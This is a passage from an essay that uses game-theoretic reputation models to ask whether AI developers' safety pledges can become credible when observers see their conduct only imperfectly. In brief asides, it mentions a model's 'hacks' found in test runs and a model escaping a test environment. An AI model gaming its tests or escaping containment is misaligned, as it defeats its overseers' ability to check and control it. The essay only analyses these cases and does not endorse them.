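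Starting from 1%, six doublings raise the reputation to 2%, 4%, 8%, 16%, 32% and finally 64%. Observers then trust the developer in every later generation, because the chance that it is committed is already more than 50%. It can therefore face distrust at most six times. In the worst case, those six generations all come first and it earns nothing in them, followed by 2 per generation forever. With a discount factor of *δ*, that is worth the same as a steady payoff of

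2 × *δ*⁶

per generation. An opportunistic developer can always choose this strategy, so it can't earn less than this in any equilibrium.

At a discount factor of 0.99, the guarantee is 1.88, close to the commitment payoff of 2. At 0.9, it is only 1.06. A developer that observers never trust can earn 1 by breaking every pledge, so the guarantee exceeds this only if the discount factor is above about 0.89. With a better starting reputation of 20%, as in the earlier examples, the developer can face distrust at most twice, and the threshold falls to 0.71.

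Milgrom and Roberts had already found a similar limit in the chain-store game. In one of their examples, staying out is worth at least three-quarters as much to a competitor as entering unopposed. If competitors think there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the chain always fights, at most four will challenge a chain that does fight every time, and at most nine will if they think the chance is one in a million.

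The limit rises much faster when misplaced trust does great harm. In the running game, an observer gains 1 by trusting a developer that keeps its pledge and loses 1 by trusting one that breaks it. If she would instead lose 9, she needs to be 90% sure that the developer will keep its pledge before she trusts it. Each pledge it keeps while observers doubt it is then guaranteed to raise its reputation by only a ninth. Starting from a reputation of 1%, a developer might have to keep 43 pledges before observers trusted it, which would take more than 20 years at two generations a year. In the version with a known last generation, a developer with a 10% reputation would need at least 22 generations left to be trusted, instead of four. The model is therefore much less reassuring about pledges to prevent a catastrophe than about pledges to publish test results on time.

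The result also guarantees the developer a payoff, but it doesn't determine how often the developer will keep its pledges. Li and Pei (2021) study that frequency and find that a small subsidy for competitors that enter the market makes a chain store that is building a reputation fight harder, while a large subsidy removes its reason to fight. By analogy, an opportunistic developer might behave better if the public is moderately sceptical than if it is trusting, but it would stop trying if it had almost no hope of persuading anyone.

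### Pledges that nobody can see being kept

Levine and Fudenberg add a qualification for games in which the players don't move at the same time, where different strategies can look the same to observers. If no competitor challenges a chain store, for example, observers never learn whether it would have fought. In *Trust and Betrayals* (Pei 2020), a buyer first decides whether to trust a seller. If he refuses, later buyers learn nothing about how she would have treated him, so she can remain stuck with no customers however patient she is.

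The promise to stop building AI if it can't be done safely has the same problem. Both types of developer keep building until the condition is met, so generations that pass without a breach don't improve a developer's reputation. To earn trust in this promise, a developer would have to keep other pledges that come due sooner, and observers would have to believe that a developer that keeps those would also keep this one.

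### What happens when the stakes rise?

That belief is risky if stopping means giving up far more than the earlier pledges did. In *A Theory of Credibility* (1985), the economist Joel Sobel studied a related problem, in which one person relies on another for information without knowing whether that person is a friend or an enemy. An enemy may tell the truth at first, when little depends on it, and lie once the stakes are high enough to make losing all future credibility worthwhile.

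In the running game, a developer that keeps every pledge and is trusted in every future generation earns 1 more per generation than one that is distrusted. At a discount factor of 0.9, these future gains are worth 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 and so on, or 9 in total. An opportunistic developer will therefore keep a pledge if it would gain 1 by breaking it, but break the pledge if it would gain more than 9.

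If observers can see such a generation coming, it has the same effect as a known last generation. They know that an opportunistic developer will break its pledge then, so they will trust the developer only if its reputation is at least 50%. Its reputation does not rise in generations when both types were certain to keep their pledges. A developer that kept its pledge in the decisive generation would prove that it was committed, but if the prize was a permanent lead over its rivals, the proof might be of little use to observers afterwards.

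A shorter horizon makes the problem worse. Milgrom and Roberts find that a firm's reputation is worth more when the firm can use it again sooner and more often. If each generation has a 25% chance of being the last one that matters, the effective discount factor is 0.75 × 0.9, or about 0.68. The future value of being trusted then falls from 9 to about 2.1, so the developer will break a pledge once keeping it costs a little over twice as much as usual. Even with a starting reputation of 20%, the guaranteed payoff falls to 0.91, less than the developer would get from permanent distrust. If the effective discount factor were below 0.5, an opportunistic developer would not keep even its first ordinary pledge, because an extra 2 in the next generation would be worth less than 1 today.

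A leading AI developer may well be in this position if it expects the next two or three generations of models to settle the contest. It might have kept many smaller pledges before then for selfish reasons.

It is also questionable whether any developer would keep its pledges no matter how much it had to give up. Pei's model doesn't assume that any seller is committed in this way. Every seller gains something by betraying a buyer's trust, and sellers differ only in how much honest work costs them, which buyers don't know. Suppose that a trusted seller earns 1 by cheating, that honest work would cost her 0.5, and that buyers trust her only if they are at least 50% sure she will work honestly. If buyers knew her cost, she could earn at most 0.5 per round. If they thought it might be as low as 0.1, then by Pei's result she could earn up to about 0.71 per round, provided she was patient.

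A seller in Pei's model can build a reputation for having low costs, cheat, and then rebuild that reputation, because even the sellers with the lowest costs cheat occasionally in the equilibria Pei constructs. A single lapse therefore doesn't prove that a seller has high costs. Applied to AI, the model suggests that an observer who doubts that any developer is incorruptible shouldn't dismiss one after its first broken pledge, or be surprised if its conduct improves only until people trust it again.

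### Do people behave like this?

Economists have tested the theory by paying people to play short reputation games. Camerer and Weigelt's *Experimental Tests of a Sequential Equilibrium Reputation Model* (1988) used an eight-round lending game. In each round, a lender decided whether to make a loan, and a borrower who received one decided whether to repay it. Most borrowers earned more by keeping the money, but each had a small chance, set by the experimenters, of being paid more for repaying. As in the chain-store model, the theory predicts that the other borrowers will repay at first to look like this type, then default increasingly often as the last round approaches.

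After participants had played the eight-round game many times, their behaviour roughly matched the prediction, although borrowers repaid more often than predicted and kept repaying until later in the game. Camerer and Weigelt could explain the difference by assuming that lenders saw an extra 17% chance that a borrower would prefer to repay, on top of the probability set by the experiment. They called this belief a "homemade" prior because participants had brought it with them. Lenders may have held it because they thought that some people repay loans even when they could profit by keeping the money.

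In the running game, for example, if such a belief raised a developer's reputation by 17 percentage points, from 10% to 27%, an opportunistic developer would be certain to keep its pledge until only two generations were left, instead of four.

Neral and Ochs (1992), in *The Sequential Equilibrium Theory of Reputation Building*, repeated the lending game and got similar results with the original payoffs. When they changed what borrowers could earn, participants responded systematically, but in the opposite direction to the theory's prediction. Homemade priors of the kind Camerer and Weigelt had proposed couldn't explain this.

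The theory makes rather strange predictions about what happens when payoffs change. Suppose that keeping a pledge in the running game reduces the developer's payoff by 1.5 instead of 1. In the last few generations, an opportunistic developer would break its pledge exactly as often as before, because its behaviour has to keep observers undecided and their payoffs haven't changed. Observers, however, would have to trust a developer with an unbroken record 75% of the time instead of 50%, since a smaller reward would no longer persuade an opportunistic developer to keep its pledge. Most people would probably trust a developer less if it faced a stronger temptation to break its pledge.

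The experiments therefore support the general pattern of good conduct early and betrayal late better than they support exact figures, such as the 22% chance of a breach with four generations left. Camerer and Weigelt's participants also played many complete games and could learn from them when borrowers tend to default, whereas AI developers and the people who rely on them will go through their last few generations only once.

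## Why does a safety reputation fade when conduct is seen imperfectly?

An AI developer's conduct is harder to observe than a borrower's. A lender can find out whether a borrower repaid earlier loans, but a developer can skip a promised test and still release a model that causes no trouble, or run every test and release one that does. Cripps and colleagues proved that when the evidence is this ambiguous, an opportunistic player can't pass for a committed one forever.

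### The theorem and its assumptions

The theorem assumes that signals are noisy. Any report that can follow a kept pledge must also be able to follow a broken one, so no single report proves whether the developer kept its pledge. But someone who watched for long enough must be able to tell from the share of clean reports how often the developer keeps its pledge. Keeping the pledge must also go against the developer's interest in a single round (penalties could change that), and observers must have one clearly best response to a developer that keeps it.

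The running game meets these conditions if observers get one safety report per generation, which is clean 90% of the time after a kept pledge and 50% after a broken one. This report is less revealing than the one in the earlier examples, which was clean only 30% of the time after a broken pledge.

Under these assumptions, an opportunistic developer's reputation falls to zero with probability 1 as the generations pass. This is true in every Nash equilibrium, whatever the developer's discount factor and initial reputation, provided observers weren't already certain. A run of lucky reports can restore the reputation for a while, but such recoveries become less and less likely.

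An opportunistic developer's reputation for safety fades because observers learn from the evidence that it isn't committed. The same kind of evidence makes them increasingly sure of a developer that is.

### Why the pretence breaks down

Observers would be wrong to expect an opportunistic developer always to keep its pledge. If they did expect this, they would consider a bad report equally likely from either type of developer, so they would attribute it to bad luck and leave the developer's reputation unchanged. The developer could then gain 1 by breaking its pledge and lose nothing later, so it would not always keep it.

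The developer must therefore break its pledge at least occasionally, so its reports are slightly worse on average than a committed developer's. Observers who track these reports will eventually notice the difference.

This version of the argument covers equilibria in which everyone's behaviour depends only on the developer's current reputation. In other equilibria, observers might react to a bad report for reasons other than the developer's reputation, such as an understanding that one bad report always leads to a generation of distrust. Cripps and colleagues cover these with a proof by contradiction. If observers never became sure that the developer was opportunistic, its record would have to look just like a committed developer's in the long run, so observers would expect it to keep its pledge and would trust it. The developer could work out that they would trust it for many generations,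 whatever the next few reports looked like, so it would do best to break its pledge now. Observers could work this out too, and would no longer expect it to keep the pledge.

The deterrent can be small. Suppose a developer has a reputation of 90%, and observers expect an opportunistic developer to break its pledge one time in ten. A clean report raises the reputation to 90.4%, and a bad one lowers it to 86.5%. Breaking the pledge raises the chance of a bad report from 10% to 50%, so it lowers the developer's expected reputation by only about 1.5 percentage points.

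### Why seeing every breach changes the result

If observers see every breach, both types can keep their pledges forever. An opportunistic developer that broke a pledge would reveal its type immediately, and observers would never trust it again. At a discount factor of 0.9, it would gain 1 today and lose future trust worth 9. If it keeps its pledges, observers never learn its type, because it behaves just as a committed developer would.

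Mailath and Samuelson are uneasy about relying on outcomes like this, which have no counterpart once observation is even slightly imperfect. But the outcome can survive even if observers miss most breaches, as long as the evidence they do get is conclusive. Suppose 30% of breaches leave a document that could not exist if the developer had kept its pledge, and the rest leave no trace. The expected loss from a breach is then 0.3 × 9 = 2.7, which is still more than the gain of 1. Any chance of such evidence above one in nine would be enough. The risk that an instruction to skip a promised test will leak might therefore deter an opportunistic developer, even where the prospect of any number of ambiguous reports could not.

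A safety reputation can fade even when observers see every breach, if committed developers sometimes break their pledges too. Cripps and colleagues give the example of a committed type that keeps its pledge only three-quarters of the time. A breach is then a noisy signal of whether the developer is committed, so the theorem still applies. Unintended breaches, such as a model escaping from a test environment, have the same effect. For the theorem not to apply, observers would need to know why the model escaped as well as that it did.

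### How can a patient developer still profit?

The theorem seems to conflict with the last section's guarantee that a patient developer earns almost 2 per generation. Levine and Fudenberg extended that guarantee to noisy signals in 1992. Mailath and Samuelson give a shorter proof using the method from Gossner's *Simple bounds on the value of a reputation* (2011), and their proof applies directly to the running game.

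The method measures how badly observers predict the reports. They withhold trust only when they think the developer is at most 50% likely to keep its pledge, which means that they expect a clean report at most 70% of the time. If the developer is in fact keeping every pledge, the true figure is 90%. The standard measure of the resulting error, known as relative entropy, is at least

0.9 × ln(0.9 / 0.7) + 0.1 × ln(0.1 / 0.3) ≈ 0.116

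in each generation of distrust. Observers learn from their errors, so the total can't grow without limit. If the developer's initial reputation is *r*, the expected total is at most −ln *r*. For a reputation of 20%, this is 1.61, so the developer faces distrust in at most about 1.61 / 0.116 ≈ 14 generations on average. When observers see every breach, the limit is two.

If all 14 came first, the developer would be guaranteed about 2 × *δ*¹⁴ per generation, which is 1.74 at a discount factor *δ* of 0.99 but 0.46 at 0.9. The guarantee is better than permanent distrust only if *δ* is above about 0.95, compared with 0.71 when observers see every breach. *Stochastic Control Approach to Reputation Games* (Dalkıran and Yüksel, 2016) has since refined the guarantee for developers with a given discount factor, so the exact threshold may be lower.

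For an extremely patient developer, though, uncertainty about its type becomes more valuable when signals are noisy. If everyone knew it was opportunistic, it could earn at most 1.75 per generation with these reports, by a formula that Cripps and colleagues give. Observers could keep it honest only by withdrawing their trust after bad reports, some of which would be undeserved. At a discount factor of 0.995, a developer with a 20% reputation is guaranteed about 1.86.

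The guarantee and the theorem are compatible because the guarantee covers payoffs counted from the first generation, while the theorem describes the distant future. Even at a discount factor of 0.99, a payoff 500 generations away is worth less than 1% of the same payoff today. The guarantee also shrinks as the developer's reputation falls. At that discount factor, once the reputation is below about one in 3,000, the guaranteed payoff is lower than the payoff from being permanently distrusted. An opportunistic developer's reputation will eventually fall below that level and stay there.

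Once observers know the developer is opportunistic, its conduct depends on how noisy the reports are. Mailath and Samuelson consider a report that is clean two-thirds of the time after a kept pledge and one-third of the time after a broken one. In the only equilibrium, the developer breaks every pledge and observers never trust it. With more revealing reports, which are clean 90% of the time after a kept pledge and 50% after a broken one, a patient developer could still keep some pledges for fear of losing business after bad reports. It would then have a reputation only in the looser sense, since observers would already know its type, and this outcome isn't guaranteed.

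### When the developer can't see what observers think

So far, we have assumed that all observers read the same reports, so the developer can work out its own reputation. In practice, a large customer may also learn from its own use of a model, and a regulator from confidential inspections. *Disappearing Private Reputations in Long-Run Relationships* (Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson, 2004) extends the theorem to these private beliefs. It also covers long-lived observers, such as governments, for which other reputation results are weaker.

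Cripps and colleagues show that a reputation fades even when the developer can't see observers' beliefs. Breaking a pledge does little damage once observers have nearly made up their minds, and the developer eventually learns when it has reached that point. If a customer becomes convinced that the developer is committed and acts accordingly for long enough, the developer can infer this from the signals it receives about the customer's behaviour. The result depends on the assumption that those signals are informative, just as the original theorem assumes that observers' signals are.

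The same paper also shows that, for any given game, a single deadline for the loss of reputation applies to every equilibrium. The first theorem left open the possibility that a reputation could last a million generations in some equilibria and a billion in others. Under the stronger result, there is, for example, some generation after which an opportunistic developer's reputation stays below 5% with more than 95% probability, whichever equilibrium the players are in. Because the proof is by contradiction, it doesn't show when that generation comes, which could be the tenth or the ten-thousandth.

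### How long does it take?

The speed is easier to estimate if we fix the developer's behaviour and assume that observers know how each type behaves. Suppose they start with odds of 9 to 1 that the developer is committed, a reputation of 90%. How long will the odds take to reverse to 1 to 9?

Under Bayes' rule, each report multiplies the odds by the probability of that report from a committed developer, divided by its probability from an opportunistic one. If the opportunistic type always breaks its pledge, a clean report multiplies the odds by 0.9 / 0.5 = 1.8, and a bad one multiplies them by 0.1 / 0.5 = 0.2. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so the average change per generation is

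0.5 × ln 1.8 + 0.5 × ln 0.2 ≈ −0.511

For the odds to fall from 9 to 1 in a developer's favour to 1 to 9, their logarithm has to fall by 2 × ln 9 ≈ 4.394. At an average of 0.511 per generation, that takes 8.6 generations, or about nine. Luck can make a big difference over so few generations. One in 16 of these developers would start with four clean reports in a row, which would raise the odds to about 94 to 1 in their favour.

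Now suppose that the opportunistic type breaks its pledge only one time in ten. Its chance of a clean report is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.86, very close to a committed developer's 0.9. The average change is

0.86 × ln(0.9 / 0.86) + 0.14 × ln(0.1 / 0.14) ≈ −0.0080

and the same fall takes about 550 generations. At two generations a year, that is roughly 275 years, compared with a little over four for a developer that always breaks its pledge. Breaking the pledge a tenth as often makes the developer about 64 times harder to expose.

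The quality of the reports matters too. The table gives the average number of generations for three kinds of report, all of which are clean 90% of the time when the developer has kept its pledge.

| Chance of a clean report after a breach | Developer always breaks its pledge | Developer breaks it one time in ten |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 4 | 255 |
| 50% | 9 | 550 |
| 85% | 360 | 32,000 |

These figures measure how fast observers learn, not how an opportunistic developer would choose to behave. In the running game, observers would trust a developer they expected to keep nine pledges in ten, even if they were certain it was opportunistic, so it would have no reason to stop at one breach in ten. But the figures show that occasional breaches are very hard to detect from noisy reports. This matters most for pledges to prevent a catastrophe, where one breach in ten could be far too many.

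### What are the reports in AI?

Outside observers have to judge AI developers' safety conduct from several sources, including system cards, incidents and leaks, rather than from a single report with known error rates. To estimate the error rates of these sources, they would need to know which pledges the developers had broken, but they can't see this.

In a system card, a developer describes how it tested a new model and what it found. Because the developer writes the card itself, a company that cut corners can still publish one that looks thorough. If such a company would produce a clean card 85% of the time, observers would need the 360 generations in the table's bottom row to expose it from its cards alone, even if it broke every pledge. Observers learn more when a card contains results that outsiders can reproduce, or when a developer fails to publish a card by the date it promised.

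Incidents are harder to hide but harder to interpret, because a careful developer can have an accident and a careless one can avoid them for years by luck. A developer that looks harder for incidents will also find more of them. Anthropic found Claude's hacks by reviewing its own test runs, and a company that never did such a review would have had no hacks to disclose. If committed developers search more thoroughly, a disclosed incident might be evidence of commitment. Observers would then need to know how hard each company had looked to tell whether a disclosure should raise or lower its reputation.

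Leaks are rare, and their absence is hard to interpret because employees may stay silent either because the company is behaving well or because they fear the consequences of speaking. Some leaks reveal more about a developer's type than its conduct, such as those showing how executives talk about safety in private. Mailath and Samuelson analyse such news in a version of the game in which observers also see every breach. If each generation brings a piece of news that points to the right type 60% of the time, observers will eventually learn that an opportunistic developer is opportunistic, even if it keeps every pledge. Yet a very patient developer is guaranteed a payoff of about 1.77 per generation, because keeping a pledge when observers expect a breach sharply improves its reputation. If the news is right 80% of the time, the guarantee disappears.

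Customers and recruits also learn from each other's choices, but this may not help them much. *Reputation Building under Observational Learning* (2020) shows that such learning can be arbitrarily slow, even if each observer cares only about her own round.

The theorem doesn't cover a developer's promise to stop building AI if it can't be done safely, because until that condition is met, no report can distinguish a developer that would keep the promise from one that wouldn't. A reputation for being willing to stop may therefore last indefinitely, but only because the promise hasn't been tested.

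### Does the long run matter with so few generations?

Mailath and Samuelson give several reasons to care about the long run even though the developer heavily discounts it. One is that an analyst often doesn't know how old a relationship is, and may be looking at it long after the early effects have worn off. This reason is weak for AI companies, since we know roughly when the leading ones started making safety pledges. Another is that a social planner would care about all the observers, including those who arrive late. This applies strongly to AI, because a breach 15 generations from now could do as much harm as one today, however little the developer cares about it now.

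Cripps and colleagues take their theorem to mean that a model of lasting reputations needs something that keeps renewing observers' uncertainty, such as occasional changes in the developer's type. For an industry that may have only a few decisive generations left, it is more urgent that a reputation can fade too slowly. If the developer that starts at 9 to 1 breaks every pledge, three generations of reports that are clean half the time will typically lower the odds only to about 2 to 1 in its favour. Observers would still give it a reputation of about 66% and trust it.

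The guarantee for patient developers also helps little over such a short period, because it allows up to 14 generations of distrust, which may be longer than the whole contest. An opportunistic developer with a 20% reputation therefore gets little reason from it to start keeping its pledges.

More frequent evidence would speed up learning, since the calculation depends on the number of independent reports, not the number of models. If a developer broke its pledge throughout one generation, nine independent reports on that generation would expose it about as well as one report on each of nine generations. But nine news articles about the same system card would count as only one report.

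## What happens when observers remember only the recent past?

The observers in the last section remember every report, so they eventually identify an opportunistic developer. Real observers often can't look back that far. The Better Business Bureau reports complaints from only the last three years (*Reputation Building under Observational Learning*), and shop ratings on the Chinese marketplace TMall cover two weeks (Pei 2024, *Reputation Effects under Short Memories*). A graduate choosing between two AI developers may have followed the industry for two years, or about four model generations.

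Liu and Skrzypacz (2014), in *Limited records and reputation bubbles*, studied a market in which newcomers see only the last few periods of a long-lived player's conduct. Because newcomers can't see older breaches, they stay uncertain about the player's type. An opportunistic player can behave well until its visible record is clean, exploit the trust this brings, and then start again.

### One full cycle

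Their model isn't about AI, but one change to the running game produces such a cycle. Suppose breaking the pledge while trusted earns the developer 4 instead of 3. The developer then gains 2 from a breach if observers trust it, and still gains 1 if they don't. Liu and Skrzypacz also assume that trust makes a breach more tempting.

Observers can see only the last *K* generations. In this example, *K* is 3, observers see every breach in that window, the discount factor is 0.9, and 20% of developers are committed. The game has run so long that nobody knows when it started. The table shows one stable outcome.

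| What observers see | How often they trust the developer | Chance that an opportunistic developer keeps its pledge |
|---|---|---|
| A breach in the last generation | 28% | 50% |
| One kept pledge since the latest breach | 76% | 50% |
| Two kept pledges since the latest breach | 93% | 50% |
| Three kept pledges and no breach | 100% | 0% |

An opportunistic developer with a clean record has everyone's trust, and it earns 4 by breaking its pledge. In the next generation, observers can see the breach and know for certain that the developer is opportunistic, so only 28% trust it. If it keeps its pledge in that generation, it earns 0.57 on average. Keeping the next two pledges earns it 1.52 and then 1.87. After that, observers can no longer see the breach, and the developer can exploit its clean record again. Over the four generations it earns about 7.95, almost as much as the 8 it would earn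 by keeping every pledge with everyone's trust. It also gets the largest payoff first, which makes the cycle slightly better for a developer that discounts the future.

Trust has to rise along the way because the temptation to break the pledge also rises. A developer that keeps its pledge gives up 1.28 on average when 28% of observers trust it, and 1.76 when 76% do. It will resist the larger temptation only if the next step brings more trust than the last one did. Under the running game's original payoffs, by contrast, the temptation is always 1, and a single kept pledge would raise trust from 44% to 100%.

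Few recoveries go this smoothly, because an opportunistic developer keeps each pledge only half the time and any breach sends it back to the first row. It keeps three in a row one time in eight, and in the long run it has a clean record in one generation out of 15. A committed developer always has a clean record, so by Bayes' rule a developer with a clean record has a reputation of 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 1/15), or 79%. Newcomers are right to trust such a developer, even though every opportunistic developer with a clean record is about to break its pledge.

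The cycle depends on some developers being committed. Without them, a clean record would signal an imminent breach, so nobody would trust it and no developer would bother to earn one. In *Limited Records and Reputation*, Liu and Skrzypacz (2009) report that when records are limited, play differs strikingly between games with and without uncertainty about a player's type.

Forgetting also protects the developer from permanent ruin. In the last section, the guaranteed payoff shrank as the developer's reputation fell, but Liu and Skrzypacz's guarantee holds after any history, to within a small margin, if the record is long enough. In the running game, the guarantee is 2 × *δ*ᴷ per generation, because at worst the developer must keep its pledges for *K* generations without being trusted. If *K* is 5, that is 1.90 at a discount factor *δ* of 0.99, but 1.18 at 0.9.

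### Reputation bubbles

In the third row of the table, 93% of observers who can see the breach trust the developer, even though they know it is opportunistic. They trust it because it is close to a clean record and has a reason to behave for now. Liu and Skrzypacz call this a reputation bubble. In a financial bubble, someone may buy an overpriced share because she expects a less informed person to pay even more for it. The informed observers here don't sell anything, but they benefit because the developer behaves well, which it does only because later newcomers won't know about the breach.

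An observer who faces a known opportunist in the one-round game gets a payoff of 1. In the second and third rows, she gets 1.5 on average. The newcomers bear the loss, since a newcomer who trusts an opportunistic developer with a clean record gets 0.

A company might sign a one-year contract with an AI developer soon after a scandal, expecting the developer to behave well while it rebuilds its reputation. This could be sensible even if the company is sure the developer hasn't changed. A developer with a clean record would still be the safer choice in this example, with a 79% chance of keeping its pledge compared with 50% for the one with the recent scandal, because most developers with clean records are committed.

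### Can a short memory be better than a long one?

Pei's short-memory model reverses one assumption, which leads to a more optimistic conclusion. It covers games in which players give up less by behaving well when others trust them. In his example, a seller customises goods for a buyer who may return part of the order. A returned shirt with someone else's logo is hard to resell, so customising costs the seller more when the buyer is likely to return the goods.

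Suppose a developer gives up 1 by keeping its pledge when observers trust it, and 1.5 when they don't. To rebuild a lost reputation, it would have to keep its pledge while observers distrust it, so it would do this only for a reward of at least 1.5. But a reward that large would also have stopped it from breaking the pledge for a gain of 1 while observers still trusted it. A developer willing to rebuild its reputation would therefore not have broken its pledge in the first place.

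Pei proves that this rules out the cycle. In any equilibrium, a developer that has kept its last *K* pledges breaks the next one in at most one generation. Observers don't know how long the game has lasted, so they think it very unlikely that they have arrived in that generation, and they trust a clean record. A patient developer can therefore earn approximately its commitment payoff by keeping every pledge, even if observers remember only one generation. The result also doesn't require observers to know the order of events, because in Pei's model they see only how many times the developer took each action in the last *K* generations.

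This guarantees what the developer can earn, but the developer might earn as much by behaving worse. Pei finds that observers are sure to do about as well as possible only if *K* is below some cutoff. A longer memory means that more people see each breach, but it can weaken their reasons for punishing it. If a developer breaks its pledge once every *K* generations, every observer sees exactly one breach but doesn't know when it happened, so she puts the chance of another one now at 1/*K*. Given observers' payoffs in the running game, she trusts the developer if that chance is below 50%. At *K* = 3 it is 33%, so the developer can keep breaking one pledge in three without losing observers' trust.

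The same calculation gives a more favourable result for pledges about catastrophes. An observer who must be 90% sure before trusting the developer will not overlook one breach in five generations, or one in nine. Regular breaches go unpunished only when her memory is longer than ten generations.

Seeing the exact order of events can make matters worse, because observers can then base their response on when a breach happened. In the table above, they distrust a developer that broke its pledge in the last generation but mostly forgive one that broke it three generations ago. Observers who saw only the totals would see one breach and two kept pledges in both cases. Pei argues that these observers can't adjust their punishments to the timing of a breach, so a developer that has lost its reputation faces punishment after more of its possible histories.

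Which model fits AI depends on whether trust makes breaking a pledge more or less tempting, and that probably varies between pledges. A trusted developer that skips a safety test has more customers for the untested model and fewer people checking, which favours the cycle. But trust might make a pledge to give outside evaluators full access easier to keep, because a developer that expects them to treat it fairly has less to fear from letting them in.

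### Copying others and paying to look

Customers who can't see far into a developer's past may look at what other customers do instead. *Reputation Building under Observational Learning* shows that this can keep a seller from benefiting from a good record. Each customer in the model sees the seller's last *K* actions and at least the previous customer's choice. In that outcome, the first customer refuses to trust the seller, and nearly all later customers copy the one before them, while a few go by the seller's latest conduct.

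A seller who always works hard will eventually win customers over, since they never settle on distrust for good. But a more patient seller waits longer, and the wait can cancel out everything she would have gained from being trusted. This happens only if customers initially think the seller is fairly unlikely to be committed to working hard. Customers are cautious because they suspect that a seller with a good recent record is about to exploit it. Limited memory alone doesn't produce the problem. If a seller gives up less by behaving well when customers trust her, and customers see only the last period and not each other's choices, a patient seller earns her commitment payoff in every equilibrium.

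Better private evidence can break the pattern, but only if it is far more likely to appear when the seller is working hard than when he isn't. A customer who sees such evidence will stop copying the others. For an AI developer's corporate customers, it might come from a test of their own that a model built without the promised safety work would almost never pass. If such a model passed half as often as one built with that work, the customers might all keep copying each other.

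Observers can also leave records unread because reading them takes effort. *Reputation Effects with Endogenous Records* (Pei, 2023) describes a 2011 model by Liu in which each short-lived player decides how much information to acquire about the long-lived player's past. The cycle in the table would not hold unchanged if observers had this choice. In every row, trusting the developer is at least as good as distrusting it, so an observer who trusted blindly would do as well as one who had checked. If checking took any effort, observers wouldn't do it, and an opportunistic developer would then have no reason to keep its pledges.

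Opportunistic developers therefore have to break their pledges often enough to make checking worthwhile. Suppose that 60% of developers are committed and the others always break their pledges. In the running game, an observer who trusts everyone gets 1.8 on average. One who checks the last generation can trust only the committed developers and gets 2.2, so checking is worth up to 0.4 to her. But if everyone checked, the opportunistic developers would start to keep their pledges and checking would become less valuable, so some observers have to remain uninformed and some developers have to take advantage of them.

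### What if the developer can erase its record?

In the models so far, breaches disappear from the record with age. In Pei's own model in the endogenous-records paper, the long-lived player, a seller, can delete them. After each period, an opportunistic seller can pay to erase what it has just done, which costs less than supplying a good product. An honest seller always supplies good products and never erases anything. Customers see the remaining record but don't know how old the seller is or how much it has erased.

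An empty record then becomes suspicious, and more so the longer developers are expected to last. Suppose 90% of developers are committed, and each developer has a 1% chance of leaving the industry after each generation, so it lasts 100 generations on average. The other 10% break every pledge and erase every breach. Only one committed developer in 100 is new enough to have an empty record, while all the opportunistic ones have one. By Bayes' rule, a developer with an empty record has a reputation of only 0.009 / 0.109, or about 8%. If developers lasted ten generations on average, it would be 47%.

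A developer can try to prove itself by building up a long record of kept pledges, but an opportunistic one will do so for only a limited time. Suppose that erasing a breach costs 0.2 in the running game. Breaking a pledge and erasing the breach then gains the developer 0.8 and leaves its record unchanged. It will keep the pledge only if one more entry in its record raises its future payoffs by at least 0.8, or 0.89 before discounting by 0.9. Its future payoffs must total between 10, if observers never trust it, and 30, if they always trust it and it breaks every pledge. This range of 20 allows at most 22 such increases.

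For a sufficiently long-lived developer, 22 entries would be too few to convince anyone. Pei shows that the two requirements eventually conflict, and that an opportunistic seller must then reveal itself early with some probability, because this improves the reputation of sellers that don't. Once exposed, it earns no more than if nobody ever trusted it. Its expected payoff from the start must therefore be about the same, which is 1 per generation in the running game, however patient it is.

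This holds in every equilibrium, even if observers initially think the seller is very probably committed. Observers do only about as well as they would if they knew each seller's type and opportunistic sellers never supplied a good product. Averaged over a long life, the chance that an opportunistic seller supplies a good product falls towards zero. The prospect of a good reputation still gives it some reason to do so at times, but those times become very rare.

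Letting honest sellers disclose less raises an opportunistic seller's payoff only if honest sellers are common. In the August 2023 version of Pei's paper, honest sellers can commit to any rule for reporting the length of their record, such as showing only half of it. Under any such rule, a long-lived opportunistic seller can't earn more than it would if customers received no information. In the running game, uninformed observers would trust nobody if fewer than 50% of developers were committed, so an opportunistic developer would still earn only about 1 per generation. If more than 50% were committed, uninformed observers would trust everyone, and committed developers could raise the opportunistic developer's payoff by disclosing less. *Community Enforcement with Endogenous Records* (Pei, 2025) shows that full cooperation is impossible in a community where everyone is long-lived and anyone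 can erase records, however patient the members are. AI developers that watch each other's records before deciding how careful to be are in a similar position.

If erasing records costs enough, a patient opportunistic seller can again earn nearly its commitment payoff, even when honest sellers are rare, and it never erases anything.

### Evidence from online sellers

Online marketplaces offer some indirect evidence for the model. Pei cites Nosko and Tadelis (2015), who found that 99.3% of eBay reviews were positive, even though far more than 0.7% of buyers had complained to customer service. He also cites Livingston (2005), who found that sellers' sales depended mostly on how long their good records were. Both findings match what the model predicts when bad reviews are easy to remove. Customers learn little from the absence of complaints, so they look at the number of good reviews instead.

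But many of the missing reviews may never have been written. Pei also mentions research showing that some eBay sellers retaliated against buyers who criticised them, which made posting a negative review riskier than posting a positive one. The public record looks the same whether an unhappy buyer stays silent or deletes her review in exchange for a gift card. The eBay figures show that a public record can miss most of the dissatisfaction, but they are weaker evidence about why.

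The theorem is less worrying in the case of AI developers because it depends on customers not knowing the seller's age, and anyone can look up when a leading AI company was founded and which models it has released. If a company has released ten models and published safety reports on four, outsiders can see that six reports are missing. Erasure is a bigger danger for events outsiders had no reason to expect, such as a complaint an employee withdrew as part of a settlement, or a quiet amendment to a safety policy.

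### Which records should last?

Even if forgetting breaches helps opportunistic developers, keeping every record forever is not always best. *Memory and Markets* (Kovbasyuk and Spagnolo, 2021) shows that permanent records can destroy a market when sellers change over time. In the model, sellers switch between high and low quality at random, buyers leave honest feedback, and an intermediary such as a ratings site or credit bureau decides how long to display the feedback.

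Suppose a good product is worth 2, a bad one is worth nothing, and either costs the seller 1. Buyers need to be at least 50% sure of getting a good product, but only 40% of sellers are good at any time. As a seller's bad review ages, the chance that he has become good rises from zero towards 40%, but it never reaches 50%. Nobody buys from him again, so he can never earn a better review. Every good seller eventually turns bad and gets a bad review, so in the long run all trade stops.

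Deleting bad reviews lets these sellers back into the market, but the intermediary mustn't do it too soon. More than 50% of the sellers without reviews have to be good, even though only 40% of all sellers are. This is possible if recent bad reviews keep enough bad sellers out of the unreviewed group. Good reviews lower the group's average quality, because a seller who has one no longer needs to sell as an unknown. The longer good reviews last, the more good sellers leave the group. Kovbasyuk and Spagnolo conclude that in a market with low average quality, bad records should last a long time and good ones should expire quickly.

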